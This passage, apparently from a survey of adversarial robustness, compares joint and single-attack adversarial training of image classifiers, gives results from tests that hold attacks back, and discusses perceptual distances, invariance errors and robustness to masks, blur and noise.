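| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 71.0% and 66.2% | 65.7% and 62.5% | 61.1% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 91.4% and 94.6% | 89.6% and 85.6% | 83.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% | 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, joint training reduced accuracy by about five points under ℓ∞ attacks and four under ℓ1 attacks, compared with training on that attack alone. When the attacker could choose either attack, joint training gave 61.1% accuracy, compared with 16.4% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 53.1% for the ℓ1-trained one. The jointly trained networks fitted the training data perfectly, so some of the loss may come from having too few images rather than from a conflict between the attacks.

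Joint training did worst on MNIST with three norms, although MNIST is the easiest data set. The network had learned to threshold its inputs, which resists ℓ∞ attacks but also masks the gradient that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks rely on. The training loss therefore fell without a matching gain in robustness. Because these gradient-based attacks failed during training, the result doesn't prove that the three kinds of robustness conflict to that extent.

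Training on several attacks also takes longer, since each update runs all of them, and it doesn't cover an attacker who combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker a share β of the spatial budget and a share 1 − β of the ℓ∞ budget, the jointly trained networks' accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered the CIFAR-10 figure much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing norms instead of using the stronger one alone. If the full ℓ∞ budget shifts the score by $a$ and the full ℓ1 budget shifts it by $b$, then using a fraction $\beta$ of the first and $1-\beta$ of the second shifts it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which never exceeds the larger of $a$ and $b$. A rotation doesn't add to the score in this way, because it gives the attacker a new starting image, which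 may already be closer to the boundary.

Adversarial training can also miss an easy solution. Rotating the CIFAR-10 images left black pixels at their edges, so a system could detect the rotated images and pass them to the rotation-trained network. This would have given better average accuracy over the two attacks than either joint network achieved, but neither learned to do it.

### Attacks held back for testing

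A defender can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kang and colleagues therefore built a test from attacks that designers are asked not to use in training. It includes ℓ1 changes, an elastic attack that warps the image, an attack that alters the frequency values in the image's JPEG encoding, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack searches for the most damaging settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The last column averages the scores for these six attacks, each calculated like the ℓ∞ score above.

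| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 steps | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The ℓ2 budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over a photograph, 2,400 changes each value by about six steps.

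Adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training. Even the weakest ℓ∞ training more than doubled the standard network's score. Beyond 8 steps, however, more ℓ∞ training made networks worse against ℓ2 and unforeseen attacks while their ℓ∞ score was still high. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain this, because the network trained with the larger ℓ2 budget was less accurate on clean images than any ℓ∞-trained network and still scored 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong ℓ∞ training fits networks to ℓ∞ changes at the expense of other kinds, and they recommend ℓ2 training as the baseline.

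Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training directly on any one of the attacks gave scores above 80 for that attack, so the networks were still far less robust to unforeseen attacks than they could have been if the designer had known which attack to train on.

Some training methods that don't use attack examples also helped. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy. The better ℓ2-trained networks scored more than twice as high, but they were trained on only the 100 classes, while the AugMix network was trained on all 1,000.

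Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test in a later version of the same paper, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a differentiable function $A(x, \delta)$ of the image and hidden settings δ, and PGD searches over δ instead of pixels. In the "wood" attack, for example, δ controls a pattern of concentric rings laid over the picture. Their main score is plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks on ImageNet at medium strength. They checked in a study with human viewers that the pictures were still recognisable at this strength.

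| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

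DINOv2, a large transformer trained on 142 million images without labels, scored slightly higher on the unforeseen attacks than the adversarially trained ViT-B/16, but it is also larger and more accurate on clean images. The two models kept about the same share of their clean accuracy under these attacks, 32% for DINOv2 and 34% for ViT-B/16. Another table in the same paper lists DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, probably by mistake, since that is its average on the unforeseen attacks.

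The models ranked differently depending on the attack, which the averages don't show. Under the JPEG attack, the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 kept 52.6% accuracy, DINOv2 14.3% and the ConvNeXt none. Under "kaleidoscope", which overlays coloured polygons, DINOv2 kept 46.2%, the ConvNeXt 16.1% and the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 8.1%. Adversarial training seems to help most against attacks that resemble a faint pattern spread over the image. Scale and varied training data may help more against large, plainly visible shapes.

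### Replacing the norm with a measure of similarity

If the trouble is that each norm covers only some of the changes people overlook, one could train on all such changes at once. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi took this approach in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They measured the distance between two images by passing both through a neural network and comparing the activations:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2,$$

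where $\phi(x)$ collects the network's normalised activations from several layers. Their perceptual adversarial training then minimises the loss at the worst image with $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Such a budget can admit a slight shift, a change of colour or a faint pattern, because none of these needs to alter the activations much.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes against ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks, none of which they had used in training. When the attacker could choose any of the five, it was more than twice as accurate as the next best method. This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on the training attack. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such methods were hard to compare because each was tested on different attacks and no common test was broad enough.

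Like a norm, the learned measure only approximates human judgement. It comes from a neural network that may itself be open to attack, so an image could count as close to the original while looking clearly different to a person. The measure also concentrates on changes that people hardly notice, so there is less reason to expect protection from visible ones, such as the polygons in the kaleidoscope attack.

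### When a classifier becomes too insensitive

A classifier can also err by keeping its answer when the true class has changed. The larger the region in which the classifier is trained to give the same answer, the more likely that region is to contain images that belong to another class.

On MNIST, for example, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 can draw a white line ten pixels long, which may be enough to close the open top of a 4 and make it a 9. A network that resists every such change will still classify the image as a 4. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any black-and-white digit into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can label them all correctly.

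Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, but adversarially trained and certified networks kept their original answers. The certified networks had a proof that their answers would not change within the budget, so for changes within it the mistake was guaranteed. They found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this error.

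Adversarial training encourages classifiers to ignore meaningful changes because it keeps the original label on every attacked image. If an attack changes a horse so much that it really looks like a dog, training still teaches the network to call it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers found such images at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. Training with a larger budget therefore can't be a general defence against unforeseen attacks, since it protects against some changes by making the classifier insensitive to others that matter.

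### Geometric masks, blur and noise

Two recent studies tested how narrowly networks learn from altered images, using changes that don't follow the network's gradient. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons over ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned three ResNet50s for three epochs, with these masks on half of the training images. One network's masks contained only triangles in a single colour scheme, at an opacity of 64 out of 255.

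The fine-tuned networks were robust to masks made of shapes they had not been trained on. Masks of five-sided and 20-sided polygons made an ordinary ResNet50 misclassify 38.7% and 46.8% of the images it had previously classified correctly, but each fine-tuned network misclassified less than 16%. The triangle-trained network also withstood a stronger mask, made of hexagons at an opacity of 128. On an easy ten-class task with this mask, it classified 87.2% of images correctly, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 93.3% for six human participants.

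New colours were harder for the networks to handle. The network trained on one colour scheme made more errors on both of the others, and all three networks did worse on a scheme none of them had seen. Training on two schemes reduced the errors, and also varying the shapes in training helped most when everything about the mask was new. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn separately to ignore a mask's shape and its colour. Their masks were fixed patterns, so the experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned networks would resist an attacker who optimised the mask against them.

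Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (June 2026) reported a similar limit for blur and noise in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Despite the paper's title, these are ordinary corruptions, applied without regard to the network's weaknesses, rather than adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed it on noisy ones. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images but not on blurred ones.

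Gao and colleagues describe blur and noise as two families of corruption, one affecting coarse detail and the other fine detail. But they used only Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, at three strengths each, so they did not test whether training on one kind of blur helps with another.
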